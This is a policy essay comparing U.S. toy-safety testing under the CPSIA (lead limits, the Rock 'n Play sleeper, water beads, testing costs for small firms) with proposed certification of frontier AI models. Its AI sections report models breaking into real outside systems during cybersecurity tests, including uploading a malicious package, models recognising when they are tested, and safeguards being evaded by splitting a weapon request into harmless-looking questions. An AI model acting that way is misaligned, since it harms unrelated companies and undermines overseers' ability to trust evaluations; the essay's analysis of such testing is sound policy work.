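Suppose shops sell 10,000 different toys, of which 5% are unsafe, and the agency finds one unsafe toy in ten. It recalls 50 of the 500 unsafe toys. The next year, only 3% are unsafe, but the agency has hired more inspectors and finds one in four, so it recalls 75 of 300. Recalls have risen by half, even though there are 40% fewer unsafe toys and the number the agency misses has fallen from 450 to 225.

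Something like this may have happened in 2010. Kids In Danger's *KID Releases Moving Toward Safety* (2011) counted 12% more recalls that year than in 2009 but also reported "marked improvements" in oversight.

In 2010 and 2011, the CPSC presented falling toy recalls as a sign that its safeguards were working. But in the press release *Trump-Vance CPSC Breaks Biden-Era Recall Record* (2025), it presented a surge in recalls as a sign that it was "working more efficiently". Either explanation may have been right at the time, but the number of recalls alone can't confirm it.

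New rules can also raise the count, because they make some existing products illegal. In 2023 the CPSC recalled 26 nursery products, 11 of which broke new federal rules on infant sleep products, according to Kids In Danger's *Highest Number of Nursery Product Recalls in Over a Decade* (2024). The earlier fall in lead recalls is more impressive because it happened while the CPSC was applying a much stricter limit. A toy with 300 ppm of lead in its paint was legal in 2007 and illegal by late 2009.

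More imports also mean more recalls, even if the share of unsafe products stays the same. Other countries already made 90% of the toys Americans bought in 2008, according to the CPSC. Online shopping has since brought in many more small parcels. Annual shipments claimed as exempt from inspection, counting all goods and not only toys, rose from 140 million to 1 billion in a decade, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland 2024* (2024).

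Some dangerous products are missing from the recall count because the company refuses to recall them, and the CPSC can only warn the public. In 2023, it issued 35 warnings about products that could hurt children, up from five in 2022. In 2025, refusals kept 119 products of all kinds off the recall list, according to the Product Safety Letter article.

In a count of recalls, a recall of 195 bunk beds in 2021 counts the same as one of 2.2 million baby swings and rockers in 2022. If units are counted instead, a few huge recalls can dominate a year's total. The swings and rockers made up 40% of all units of children's products recalled in 2022, and the 2016 total was 29 times the 2018 total.

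Injury counts are also a poor measure. Emergency rooms treated an estimated 152,000 toy-related injuries to children under 15 in 2005 and 186,000 in 2009, according to CPSC, although toy recalls fell sharply near the end of that period. Many of these children fell or crashed while using toys that weren't defective. Lead hardly appears in injury figures, and none of the 109 lead recalls in 2007 involved a reported injury.

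### Violations at ports and in the market

The CPSC also tests products that its staff collect at ports, from importers' and manufacturers' premises, and after complaints or company reports. According to GAO, the number of children's products that broke its rules on toxic substances fell overall between fiscal years 2014 and 2024, and in most individual years. Lead violations were the most common, with 6,238 samples over the 11 years, or about 570 a year.

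That is far more than the three or four lead recalls a year in the late 2010s, so most lead violations must have ended in some other way, such as customs officers seizing the shipment. Lead recalls also rose in 2020 and 2022, during a decade in which violations mostly fell.

CPSC officials told GAO that the change in violations could reflect staffing, better compliance by industry, different products or different hazards. Smaller shipments could also lower the count, because they may not contain enough items to test. A drop in fiscal 2020 would be weak evidence that toys had become safer, because the pandemic led investigators to examine shipments remotely, and they could not use their handheld devices to screen for toxic substances.

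GAO's published totals also omit the number of products tested each year, so nobody can turn them into a violation rate. Even a rate would be hard to interpret, because inspectors target shipments that seem risky. If their targeting improved, the rate would rise even if imports as a whole were safer.

Counts of violations can also include paperwork failures, such as a missing tracking label on a toy train whose paint may be safe. *CPSC Is Shifting Toward Voluntary Standards*, by Millar and Green, reports that by November 2018 the CPSC had sent a record number of violation letters that year for missing certificates and tracking labels, including more than 600 about labels.

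### Do certified products comply more often?

CPSC's *eFiling Certificate of Compliance Study Assessment* (2018) compared shipments with and without certificates. Between October 2017 and February 2018, staff examined 843 shipments of pacifiers, baby clothes, bicycles, toys and lighters arriving at nine port areas. They looked for lead, phthalates, small parts, flammable fabrics and breaches of the toy standard, and left out paperwork violations. If a certificate didn't come with the goods, the importer had 24 hours to send it.

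| Certificate | Shipments | Shipments with a violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came with the goods | 71 | 1 | 1% |
| Arrived within 24 hours of the request | 561 | 28 | 5% |
| Arrived later | 89 | 14 | 16% |
| Never arrived | 122 | 32 | 26% |

Of the 721 shipments that eventually had a certificate, 43 (6%) contained a violation. If certification alone explained the difference between 6% and 26%, it would prevent about 77% of violations. That would be a high value for *s*, the share of hazards that a test catches.

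The true effect is probably smaller. A company that keeps good records is also likely to choose its suppliers carefully, so its products might be safer even without a compulsory test. Staff also routinely took samples when a certificate didn't arrive on time, so they may have found violations in those shipments that they would have missed in others. Because inspectors had already picked all 843 shipments for examination, the rates don't describe imports in general.

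More than half of the 75 shipments with violations had a certificate, so a certificate did not guarantee compliance either. Violations were more than three times as likely when the certificate gave a test date in a later month than the manufacturing date. Perhaps some companies tested only once the goods were finished and they needed the paperwork to ship them. Staff warned that the sample was too small to rely on this pattern.

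Certificates can be useful to inspectors even if the tests do little to improve products. A missing certificate predicted violations better than the CPSC's best existing method, which would have flagged only four of the 32 violating shipments that lacked a certificate. An AI regulator could similarly use missing or late test reports to decide which developers to examine first.

### What else changed, and whether anyone has separated it

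Several other changes could have reduced recalls or violations around the same time:

- The CPSIA's limits on lead and phthalates took effect in stages, and the toy standard became binding in February 2009.
- Companies tightened their own checks before the law required it. Mattel promised in August 2007 to test every batch of paint, and Toys "R" Us set stricter lead limits for its suppliers in early 2008.
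- In August 2009, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations rose from $1.825 million to $15 million.
- The CPSC created an import division in 2008, with staff at selected ports. In late 2011 it began testing a computer system that ranks shipments by risk.
- A recession cut American imports sharply in 2009, so fewer new products arrived.

The growth of online marketplaces, by contrast, tended to increase recalls. In 2022, 22 of the 32 recalls of children's clothing were for clothes that failed flammability standards, and Kids In Danger noted that such clothes often came from third-party sellers on shopping sites. A small seller abroad may never have heard of the testing rules, so more recalls of this kind would show that sellers skip the tests, not that the tests don't work.

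None of the analyses by Kids In Danger, the CPSC or GAO separates the effect of testing from these other changes. Durrett thought it "likely" that the CPSIA as a whole caused recalls to start falling. In Kids In Danger's *New Report from KID Shows Strong Regulations Improve Product Safety* (2015), the group's director jointly credited stronger standards, port surveillance and testing. The CPSC's 2011 account of the fall in toy recalls lists more causes, including the companies' own efforts. Another comparison, in Kids In Danger's *News Archives*, found that toy recalls and injuries dropped dramatically after the toy standard became binding. But outside testing to most of that standard didn't become compulsory until almost three years later, so the drop is better evidence for the effect of the standard than of the tests.

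Durrett also found that deaths from a particular hazard, such as strangulation by a drawstring, generally stopped once a mandatory standard covered it, except for choking on small parts. This again supports clear, binding limits, whether or not a laboratory has to test products before they are sold.

A better study could use the fact that tests for different rules became compulsory on different dates. Researchers would test random samples of toys made before and after a rule's test became compulsory, and see whether violations of that rule fell more than violations of rules whose tests came later. The CPSC's samples are poorly suited to this because its staff chose many of them for looking risky.

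The CPSIA as a whole very probably made lead in children's products rarer, since lead recalls fell by more than 90% under a much stricter limit. How much of that came from compulsory testing is unknown. Toy recalls stayed flat after 2011, which suggests that the later tests had little effect, at least as measured by recalls.

### What a count for AI models would need

No comparable series of violations exists for frontier models. California has required developers to report serious incidents only since January 2026. Incident reports also differ from violation counts, since they can include harm where no rule was broken and leave out violations that hurt no one.

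One measure would be the share of releases that break a fixed rule, such as a ban on giving usable help with a biological weapon. Evaluators would have to examine every new or substantially modified model, including those that seemed safe, and publish how many they examined and how many failed. A second measure would be serious incidents per billion conversations or per million hours of work by AI agents. Developers could supply those totals for hosted models, but nobody can count how often people use an open-weight model on their own computers. Each incident report should record who found the problem, so that better detection isn't mistaken for worse behavior.

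The effect of a certification law would in one way be easier to measure for AI models than for toys, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change, while a toy from 2006 may have been lost or repainted. If developers kept their old models, evaluators could run the same secret test on models from before and after the law.

The small number of releases is a bigger difficulty. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, and violations drop from four to two after certification begins. Even if each model's chance of violating the rule was 15% in both years, the second year would still have a 40% chance of two or fewer violations. It could take many years of data to tell a real improvement from luck.

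Models are also becoming more capable, so dangerous failures could increase even if certification worked. Evaluators could account for this by tracking hazards that the law didn't require anyone to test for, much as recalls of other products provide a comparison for children's products. They would need data from before testing became compulsory, which they could collect during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait if Congress required tracking to begin at once.

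## Which hazards the tests caught and which they missed

Compulsory tests catch hazards that someone has already identified and learned to measure, such as lead, phthalates and small parts. They missed the danger of the Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper in which about 100 babies reportedly died, because no compulsory test covered the angle at which a baby slept. They also missed many dangerous water beads, which are toys that swell in liquid. Laboratories tested the beads, but the standard was based on a wrong assumption about where in a child's body a bead would get stuck.

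### Hazards with a fixed limit

Lead is almost ideally suited to laboratory testing, because a paint sample contains a definite amount of it and two competent laboratories should get nearly the same measurement. Tests for phthalates and small parts depend only slightly more on the tester's judgment.

In the CPSC's 2018 study of certificates, 43 of the 721 shipments that had one still contained a violation of these rules. The study did not trace the cause of each violation, but the agency's paperwork rules cover some likely ones. When one company relies on another's test of a part, both must attest that nothing has invalidated the result. CPSC's *Third Party Testing of Children's Products* lists the main concerns as chemicals that enter from a material hopper or from equipment for regrinding scrap, and contamination or decay after the test.

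Suppose the plastic couplings on the wooden train pass with 20 ppm of lead. The factory then starts mixing ground-up scrap into the plastic to save money. If the scrap contains 1,000 ppm and makes up a tenth of the mixture, the new couplings contain 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 20, or 118 ppm, which is above the limit of 100. The laboratory's measurement was correct, but the factory now uses a different plastic. The company should have the new couplings tested, but it will do so only if it notices the change. Other certificates are worthless from the start because someone falsified the test report.

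### The Rock 'n Play, which no test covered

In October 2009 Fisher-Price, owned by Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, a free-standing frame that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. A designer whose son slept badly had proposed it after a pediatrician recommended raising the boy's head. The American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended since 2005 that babies sleep on their backs on a firm crib mattress. In 2006 it warned parents not to leave babies asleep in car seats, which are only slightly steeper than the Rock 'n Play.

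The sleeper had to meet the lead limits for children's products. But no rule limited its angle, and Fisher-Price did not have to show that babies could sleep safely in it, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021). Three reports by the company's own safety committee, from August 2008 to February 2009, called for research into the baby's position, and one rated the product "unacceptable" until the company had dealt with the issue. Fisher-Price never did research showing that the angle was safe. It consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician, and had parents try the sleeper at home with 62 babies.

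In 2010 the CPSC proposed limiting the incline of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected that this would ban its Rock 'n Play sleeper, and the agency left inclined sleepers out of the rule. ASTM International, the private body that publishes the toy standard, then began work on a separate voluntary standard, and a Fisher-Price engineer led the committee. The standard appeared in May 2015 and allowed inclines of up to 30 degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play. ASTM kept no written reason for the number. CPSC officials told the House committee that participants in early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a "safety factor".

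Meanwhile, the company had received several warnings. An Australian regulator objected in 2010 to its promotion of the product for sleep. In 2011 Canada refused to let Fisher-Price market it as a sleeper, and a British midwives' organization said babies must always sleep flat. The company received its first report of a death in December 2012. Two months later an American pediatrician, Roy Benaroch, wrote that using it for routine sleep was unsafe. Fisher-Price replied that the sleeper "complies with all applicable standards", none of which limited its angle at the time.

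In 2017 the CPSC's commissioners voted 5 to 0 to propose making the voluntary standard compulsory, with one change that did not affect the angle (CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2017)). Accredited laboratories would then have tested every inclined sleeper. The agency knew of 14 deaths in inclined sleepers of all makes, and its staff thought the standard could address them. By the middle of 2019 it had received reports of 59 more deaths, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2019). If the CPSC had finished the 2017 rule, a laboratory could have measured the Rock 'n Play's angle and correctly passed it, and parents would have had a certified product that was just as dangerous.

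In February 2018 CPSC staff counted 17 deaths in Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play alone. Federal law restricts what the agency may publish about a named manufacturer, so in May it warned parents only about inclined sleepers in general. In early 2019 the agency accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that identified the product. The magazine told Fisher-Price it would publish, and on April 12, 2019, the company recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

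Laboratory testing against a safe angle came even later. The final rule, CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021), limited the slope to 10 degrees and required testing by outside laboratories from June 23, 2022, more than 12 years after the launch. Congress then banned all inclined sleepers, including those already made, from November 12, 2022 (CPSC's *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants* (2023)).

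By January 2023 the CPSC had reports of about 100 deaths in the Rock 'n Play, at least eight of them after the recall (CPSC, *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers*, 2023). Fifteen babies had also died in a sleeper made by another company, Kids2 (Hoehn-Saric, *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on the Reannouncement*, 2023), so the danger was not limited to one company's design.

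The sleepers may not have caused all these deaths, and Fisher-Price could not confirm the circumstances of some of them. CPSC staff reviewed 59 of the deaths in 2019. The reports on 28 were unclear or contradictory, while the reports on 18 described babies who had started on their backs and ended up in a position that suffocated them. Babies also die in flat cribs, and Fisher-Price's consultants argued that the death rate was higher there than in the Rock 'n Play. CPSC officials replied that the consultants had greatly undercounted cribs, which families hand down or buy second-hand. If three times as many babies sleep in cribs as the consultants assumed, the true death rate in cribs is a third of their estimate.

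The better evidence comes from a study the CPSC commissioned from Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher. Mannen's team measured babies' muscle activity and oxygen levels in inclined products. They found some evidence that babies roll over more easily on an incline, and stronger evidence that a baby who ends up face down there must work harder to keep breathing and tires sooner. They concluded that none of the inclined products they examined was safe for sleep.

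Fisher-Price's home trial was very unlikely to discover this. A hundred deaths among 4.7 million sleepers is one for every 47,000 sold, so a trial of 62 babies would have had about a 0.13% chance of including a death. Mannen's study succeeded because it examined how a baby might suffocate, which did not require waiting for a death. It cost $248,000, or about five cents for each sleeper sold.

House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff recommended premarket approval for new infant products that no existing standard covers. The manufacturer would have to use studies or expert advice to show that the design was safe, and could not sell the product until the CPSC agreed. Such a rule would probably have forced Fisher-Price to do the research its safety committee wanted. But it would have depended on the judgment of the CPSC, which eight years later, with 14 deaths on record, was still prepared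 to accept a 30-degree incline.

### Water beads, which passed the wrong test

Water beads are small balls of absorbent polymer. A bead 2 mm wide can grow to 16 mm in water, and a 7 mm bead can grow to 50 mm. If a child swallows a dry bead, it can swell and block the gut.

The toy standard already included a test for this danger. A laboratory had to soak the bead in warm water for up to three days, then try to push it with a rod through a hole 20 mm wide. The size of the hole was based on the valve at the bottom of an 18-month-old's stomach, where a blockage was expected. But CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025) reports that beads usually leave the stomach before they have fully swollen, and often get stuck at the far end of the small intestine. The rod also tended to break the bead, which counted as a pass, although beads inside children had stayed whole. And the standard had no specific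 limit for acrylamide, a toxic chemical that some beads contain.

A bead that grew to 16 mm would therefore pass the test, yet one that was probably only about 13 mm wide had got stuck inside a 13-month-old girl. The small-parts rule did not cover most water-bead toys, because manufacturers sold them for children over three.

CPSC staff estimate that American emergency rooms treated 6,300 injuries from water beads between 2017 and 2022. They based the estimate on 250 cases at a sample of hospitals, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 9,600. In its announcement of the new rule, CPSC (2025) also reported at least one death, of a 10-month-old girl in 2023.

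The first recall of a water-bead toy came in December 2012. In July 2024, ASTM circulated a draft standard that would have narrowed the hole in the test gauge to 12 mm but still allowed beads that broke to pass. The CPSC proposed 9 mm that September and chose 5 mm for its final rule. Its commissioners approved the rule 2 to 0 on August 21, 2025, and it took effect on March 12, 2026, more than 13 years after the first recall.

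Europe's main toy standard is simpler. A small toy fails if it grows by more than half in any direction, so a 2 mm bead that swells past 3 mm is illegal. CPSC staff thought this limit was not enough on its own, because a large dry bead could grow by less than half and still cause a blockage. But the typical bead would have failed it, even if nobody knew which part of the intestine mattered. When regulators understand a danger poorly, a crude limit can be safer than a precise one based on a mistaken theory.

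The new American rule covers only toys, so a shop can still sell water beads for vases or potted plants without this test. A toddler who finds them on the floor faces the same danger.

### Why standards fall behind

GAO found that the CPSC had never reviewed even the lead limits. The CPSIA requires the agency to review them at least every five years and lower them if that is technologically feasible. The CPSC had also never reviewed its method for measuring lead in paint, as the act requires. The limit for paint dates from 2009 and the one for the rest of the product from 2011, so by January 2026 the agency had missed at least three reviews of the paint limit and two of the other.

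Officials blamed a lack of resources, and the agency has since proposed cutting its staff from 534 to 459. GAO found only that nobody had checked whether the limits were too high, not that they were. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers lead harmful to children even at low levels. A toy with 85 ppm of lead in its paint passes today, even if factories could easily get that down to 20 ppm.

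The agency also has no written procedure for following new research on phthalates. Its officials told GAO that they knew of no major change in the science that would justify a review.

The lead limit stays the same unless the CPSC acts to change it. The toy standard changes more often because ASTM reviews it at least every five years, and a revision becomes law within 180 days unless the CPSC finds that the change does not improve safety.

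Frequent revision is not enough either. ASTM revised the toy standard in 2016, 2017 and 2023, all after the first water-bead recall, but the 2023 version still used the 20 mm hole. For infant products, the CPSC must start from the voluntary standard and can be stricter only if it concludes that doing so would further reduce the risk of injury. It therefore often starts from a text that manufacturers helped write, as it did for inclined sleepers.

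### What tests of frontier models measure

Some dangers of frontier models resemble lead in that evaluators know what to look for. Three kinds of test are especially common before release:

| Danger | What evaluators do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Give the model flawed software or a practice network to attack | Whether it breaks in, and how much help it needs |
| Biological weapons | Ask it hard laboratory questions, or compare people working with and without it | Correct answers, or how much it improves people's plans |
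| Autonomy | Set it tasks that take skilled people a known time | How long a task it can complete reliably on its own |

Setting the pass mark is harder than running the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. The result was below 2.8 but close enough to worry Anthropic, which released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

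If the internet-only group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have been more than three times its score and above the lower mark. The result depended on how well a small group of people did without the model. The developer based the pass mark on its own rough estimate of the risk. A lead limit is also partly a judgment, but Congress set it, and it applies to every toy company.

Testing has had at least one clear success. Before releasing Claude Mythos in April 2026, Anthropic directly tested the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses and found it exceptional. Because of this result, the company gave access to selected organizations instead of the general public. But no law required the tests or the restriction, and another developer could have seen the same results and released the model to the public anyway.

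Tests of safeguards are less reliable because evaluators have to guess how people will try to get around the safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials before outsiders found ways around its guardrails in June. Like the water-bead rod, a safeguard test can apply the wrong kind of pressure. A model might pass by refusing a blunt request for help with a weapon, then answer the same request when a user splits it into ten harmless-looking questions.

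### Dangers outside the tests

A law on frontier models would leave some products outside its tests, as the toy rules left out the Rock 'n Play's angle. The July FRONTIER text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The babies in the Rock 'n Play died one at a time over more than a decade. An AI companion that encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves could kill as many people, also one at a time, and never meet that definition. Congress may reasonably want to keep catastrophic-risk testing narrow, but it would then need enforcement after release to deal with such products.

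New uses of a tested model create a similar gap. The plastic and paint in an inclined sleeper could pass every chemical test, because the danger came from how the designer combined the parts. A model might likewise pass its tests as a chatbot but become dangerous when another company connects it to a hospital's systems and lets it act on its own.

Evaluators also fail to anticipate some dangers, as their cybersecurity tests showed in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded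 that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google had confirmed a similar case.

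A cybersecurity test of this kind measures whether a model can break in, but not normally whether it will stop when it sees signs that the target is real. Evaluators could now test for that by planting such signs in a properly sealed simulation and counting how often the model stops. The danger would then become one that tests can catch, as the water-bead hazard did in 2026.

The incidents also show that testing AI models carries a risk that testing toys does not. A laboratory can smash a toy train without endangering anyone outside the building, but a badly isolated test of a hacking model can harm an unrelated company. A certification law would probably increase the number of organizations running such tests, so it would also need safety rules for the testers, including a check before each run that the test network is isolated.

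Tests of models will also go out of date much faster than tests for lead, because each generation of models may have abilities that the last one lacked. The CPSC's missed reviews suggest that ordering a busy regulator to revisit a standard every few years is not enough. Congress could instead make each AI test lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator renewed it, but an understaffed agency might then leave no test in place. Adopting an outside body's revisions by default, as the toy law does, would avoid this problem but give more influence to the companies that help write the revisions.

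Models often recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. A toy train contains the same amount of lead in the laboratory as in the nursery. The CPSC could correct its water-bead test by making the hole smaller, because beads do not adapt to a test. Evaluators can make a simulation more realistic, but a more capable model may still recognize it as a test.

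## What testing costs, and what it does to small firms

Compulsory testing costs small toy companies much more per toy than large ones, because a laboratory's fee depends on the design, not on how many copies the company sells. In 2011 CPSC staff estimated that a hypothetical small manufacturer would spend 11.7% of its revenue on the required tests, a figure Nord quoted to Congress. Staff treated any cost above 1% of revenue as potentially significant for a small business. CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, a 2021 staff review, reports that staff also found testing could be a significant cost even for a fairly large toy company.

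A testing cost of 1% of revenue matters because profits are small. Staff assumed a typical profit of 5% of revenue, so a company with $100,000 in sales keeps $5,000, and a new cost of $1,000 takes a fifth of that. If testing cost 11.7% of revenue, the same company would lose $6,700 unless it raised its prices or reduced its testing.

### A fixed fee spread over few toys

If a year's tests for a toy cost *F* and the company sells *n* of them at price *P*, testing takes *F* / (*n* × *P*) of the revenue from that toy. To keep that share at 1%, the company has to sell 100 × *F* / *P* of them a year. In the CPSC staff's example of a $200 test on a $25 toy, that is 800 toys.

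Many tests cost more than $200. A small maker of wooden toys told the agency that testing one of its low-volume products would cost $2,000 if it couldn't share tests between products. In 2010 the agency's staff put the cost of testing one toy at $3,712 to $7,348, according to Northup.

| Yearly cost of testing one design | Sales of a $25 toy needed to keep testing at 1% of revenue |
|---|---|
| $200 | 800 |
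| $2,000 | 8,000 |
| $3,712 | about 14,800 |
| $7,348 | about 29,400 |

The wooden-toy maker sells fewer than 100 a year of some designs, so even a $200 test adds at least $2 to the cost of each toy, or 8% of a $25 price. An importer that wanted to import up to 100 handmade German dolls faced at least $2,350 in tests, or $23.50 a doll, and decided they weren't worth it.

Each extra color, material or moving part can add to the cost of testing. A large toy manufacturer told Northup that it had removed accessories and movable pieces from some toys to save on tests, which it called "taking the fun out of toys". Paperwork for the repeat tests could add another 15% to 50% to the cost, according to the staff analysis that Nord quoted.

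Some of this money pays for tests that find no problems. One furniture company told the CPSC that it had spent about $13 million on a system for testing, tracking and labeling its children's furniture, although none of its parts exceeded the new lead limits. A clean result has some value when nobody has checked before, so Northup slightly overstated the case when she concluded that there was "clearly no safety benefit". But further tests of a material that keeps passing are mostly a waste.

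### How the rules reduce the bill

The CPSC began exempting such materials in 2009. Most fabrics, wood, some printing inks, and some metals and gemstones no longer need a laboratory test for lead, and the agency later added exemptions for phthalates and other chemicals. These exemptions help small companies most, since they spread each testing fee over the fewest sales.

Companies can also save money through component part testing, which lets them test a shared part or material once and use the result for every product that contains it. The importer of the red wooden train could test a batch of paint and rely on the result for its cars, blocks and puzzles too. Or the paint supplier could pay for the test and pass the report to all its customers.

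Component part testing can save a company a lot of money. The wooden-toy maker, which has about 1,000 products, estimated in 2008 that testing them all would cost $1 million each time, an average of $1,000 a product. With component part testing it pays about $50,000, or $50 a product. The $1 million was a forecast, but the company also gives the example of a single product whose testing cost fell from $2,000 to $200 or less.

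Component part testing works well for chemicals but badly for anything that depends on how a toy fits together. A test of the paint applies to any toy that uses that paint, but a test of one wheel can't show whether it will come off a different axle. One company explained that small manufacturers might make more than 50 versions of a pacifier leash or teether, with beads of different sizes and shapes, and asked the agency to let those manufacturers test only some of the versions. Staff replied that the versions might not count as identical, because size and shape can affect whether a child chokes.

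Retailers can also undo the savings. The CPSC sets only the minimum, and a retailer may insist on more tests or on a particular laboratory. A manufacturer that sells to five retailers may have to pay for the same test five times, according to Nord. Other companies miss savings because they find the rules confusing. One asked for permission to use paint test results up to a year old, which the CPSC already allowed if the results covered the same batch of paint.

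In August 2011 Congress exempted small-batch manufacturers from outside testing for some rules. A company qualifies if it earned no more than $1 million from consumer products in the previous year, a limit that rises with inflation, and made no more than 7,500 units of the product. Its products must still comply with those rules, and it must still issue certificates.

The exemption does not cover lead in paint, small parts, pacifiers, or cribs and other durable baby products. A small-batch maker of unpainted wooden toys without wheels, for children over three, might not need laboratory tests. The same company would still have to send a painted train for two-year-olds to a laboratory for the paint and small-parts tests.

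About 2,300 businesses registered for the exemption in 2019, according to the CPSC review, while staff had expected the testing rule to affect tens of thousands of small businesses. Many of these small businesses are too large to qualify. A manufacturer with 300 employees is small by the government's usual definition, but it probably earns far more than the exemption allows. An importer can use the exemption for toys from a tiny foreign workshop, but not for toys from a German factory with 75 employees if the factory's worldwide sales are too high. Middle-sized companies like these often make too many toys in total to qualify, but too few of each toy to spread the cost of testing.

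The limit also gives a growing company a reason to stop growing. A company with 50 designs that each cost $1,000 a year to test would have to pay $50,000 a year once its revenue passed the limit. That is about 5% of its revenue, which is as much as a typical company's entire profit. Some small companies suggested a better fix, requiring repeat tests after a certain number of units instead of a certain number of years. The CPSC can change the timing, but its staff did not recommend doing so, partly because longer gaps might allow more violations.

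### Closures and dropped products

The most alarming evidence about closures comes from industry groups. In January 2012 the Handmade Toy Alliance, which represented small toy businesses, gave the CPSC a list of 46 retailers that had closed or changed their business because of the CPSIA. The Alliance also listed 25 European toy makers that had limited or stopped exports to the United States. Nord attached both lists to her testimony.

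Neither list separates the companies that closed or left from those that made smaller changes. One of the 46 retailers, euroSource of Pennsylvania, was still sending comments about the rules to the CPSC in 2020. The recession was also hurting small shops in those years, and the Alliance did not try to separate the recession's effects from the law's.

The Fashion Jewelry and Accessories Trade Association surveyed its members around the same time. Of those who replied, 24% had substantially cut their range for children, 16% had dropped children's products altogether, and 92% had raised prices. Members with heavy losses had more reason to reply. Most of the reported test failures involved lead, so the stricter lead limits may have caused many of these changes.

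Individual companies give more convincing evidence of lost variety. The wooden-toy maker supported component part testing but said it had still dropped many unusual, low-volume products because of testing costs, not safety. It now designs most new toys as additions to existing ones so they can share tests. In an earlier review, several crib suppliers told the CPSC that the rules had driven makers of custom cribs out of the market.

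CPSC staff found no evidence that testing had disproportionately driven out small companies. Small businesses made up more than 98% of American makers of dolls, toys and games in both 2008 and 2017, but that percentage would barely change even if many of them closed. If 990 of 1,000 companies are small and 300 of those close, small companies still make up 98.6% of those left.

The staff's other numbers are more reassuring. The number of manufacturers in the relevant industries fell only slightly between 2008 and 2017, and the number of businesses with no employees grew. The number of crib suppliers rose a little in the decade after the new crib standards. Imports of toys, dolls and games from Germany grew from $55 million in 2011 to $69 million in 2019, though these totals could hide the loss of small German workshops.

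Testing therefore seems to have reduced the variety of toys more than the number of toy companies. Online shopping may have hidden some of the damage by making it easier to start a small business. Nobody can count the companies that never started because of the cost of testing.

Not every company wanted more relief. Two trade associations commented on the 2021 review, and one of them, which represented clothing and baby-product companies, said that changing the rules to help small firms was "not warranted". It thought the CPSC had already reduced the burden as far as it could. Both associations have many small members, so this is some evidence that the remaining costs are bearable. But established companies also benefit when the rules keep out cheaper competitors, and several commenters said they were glad to see those competitors go.

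### Who would pay for testing AI models

Testing costs a small toy company a lot compared with designing and making a few hundred toys. It adds relatively little to the cost of a frontier model because training is so expensive. The July FRONTIER text starts at 10^26 computing operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that many would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A $1 million evaluation would add less than 1% to that.

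The U.S. House of Representatives text then adds duties as a developer grows. Each tier keeps the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports on models, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, registration and a fee |
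| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

Probably only about five companies would reach the top tier. Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

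These tiers protect new entrants, perhaps too well. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to move up, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion but earned only $40 million would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to hire an auditor. The regulator could raise the limits but not lower them. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the bill would not cover it.

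The small-batch exemption makes more sense for toys than a similar one would for AI. A company that makes 500 trains can harm only the children who play with those trains, but a small company could publish a model that millions of people copy. A model's capabilities are therefore a better basis for an exemption than the size of its developer.

Published costs suggest that standard tests are cheap to run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl, Kirgis and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine public tests of coding, web browsing and similar work. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. The study did not include tests for weapons or loss of control, which can require secure facilities and scarce experts.

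Human labor costs more. *HCAST* (Rein, Becker, Deng and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on its tasks, collecting 563 attempts that took more than 1,500 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labor would cost over $150,000. The results can be reused for every model that later attempts the same tasks, just as one paint test can cover many toys.

But it will not serve them for long if models keep outgrowing the tasks. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks models can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and counts a length as within a model's reach if the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. At that rate, the tasks become about ten times as long in a year. If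 evaluators kept collecting the same number of human attempts at tasks that long, their labor costs would also rise about tenfold.

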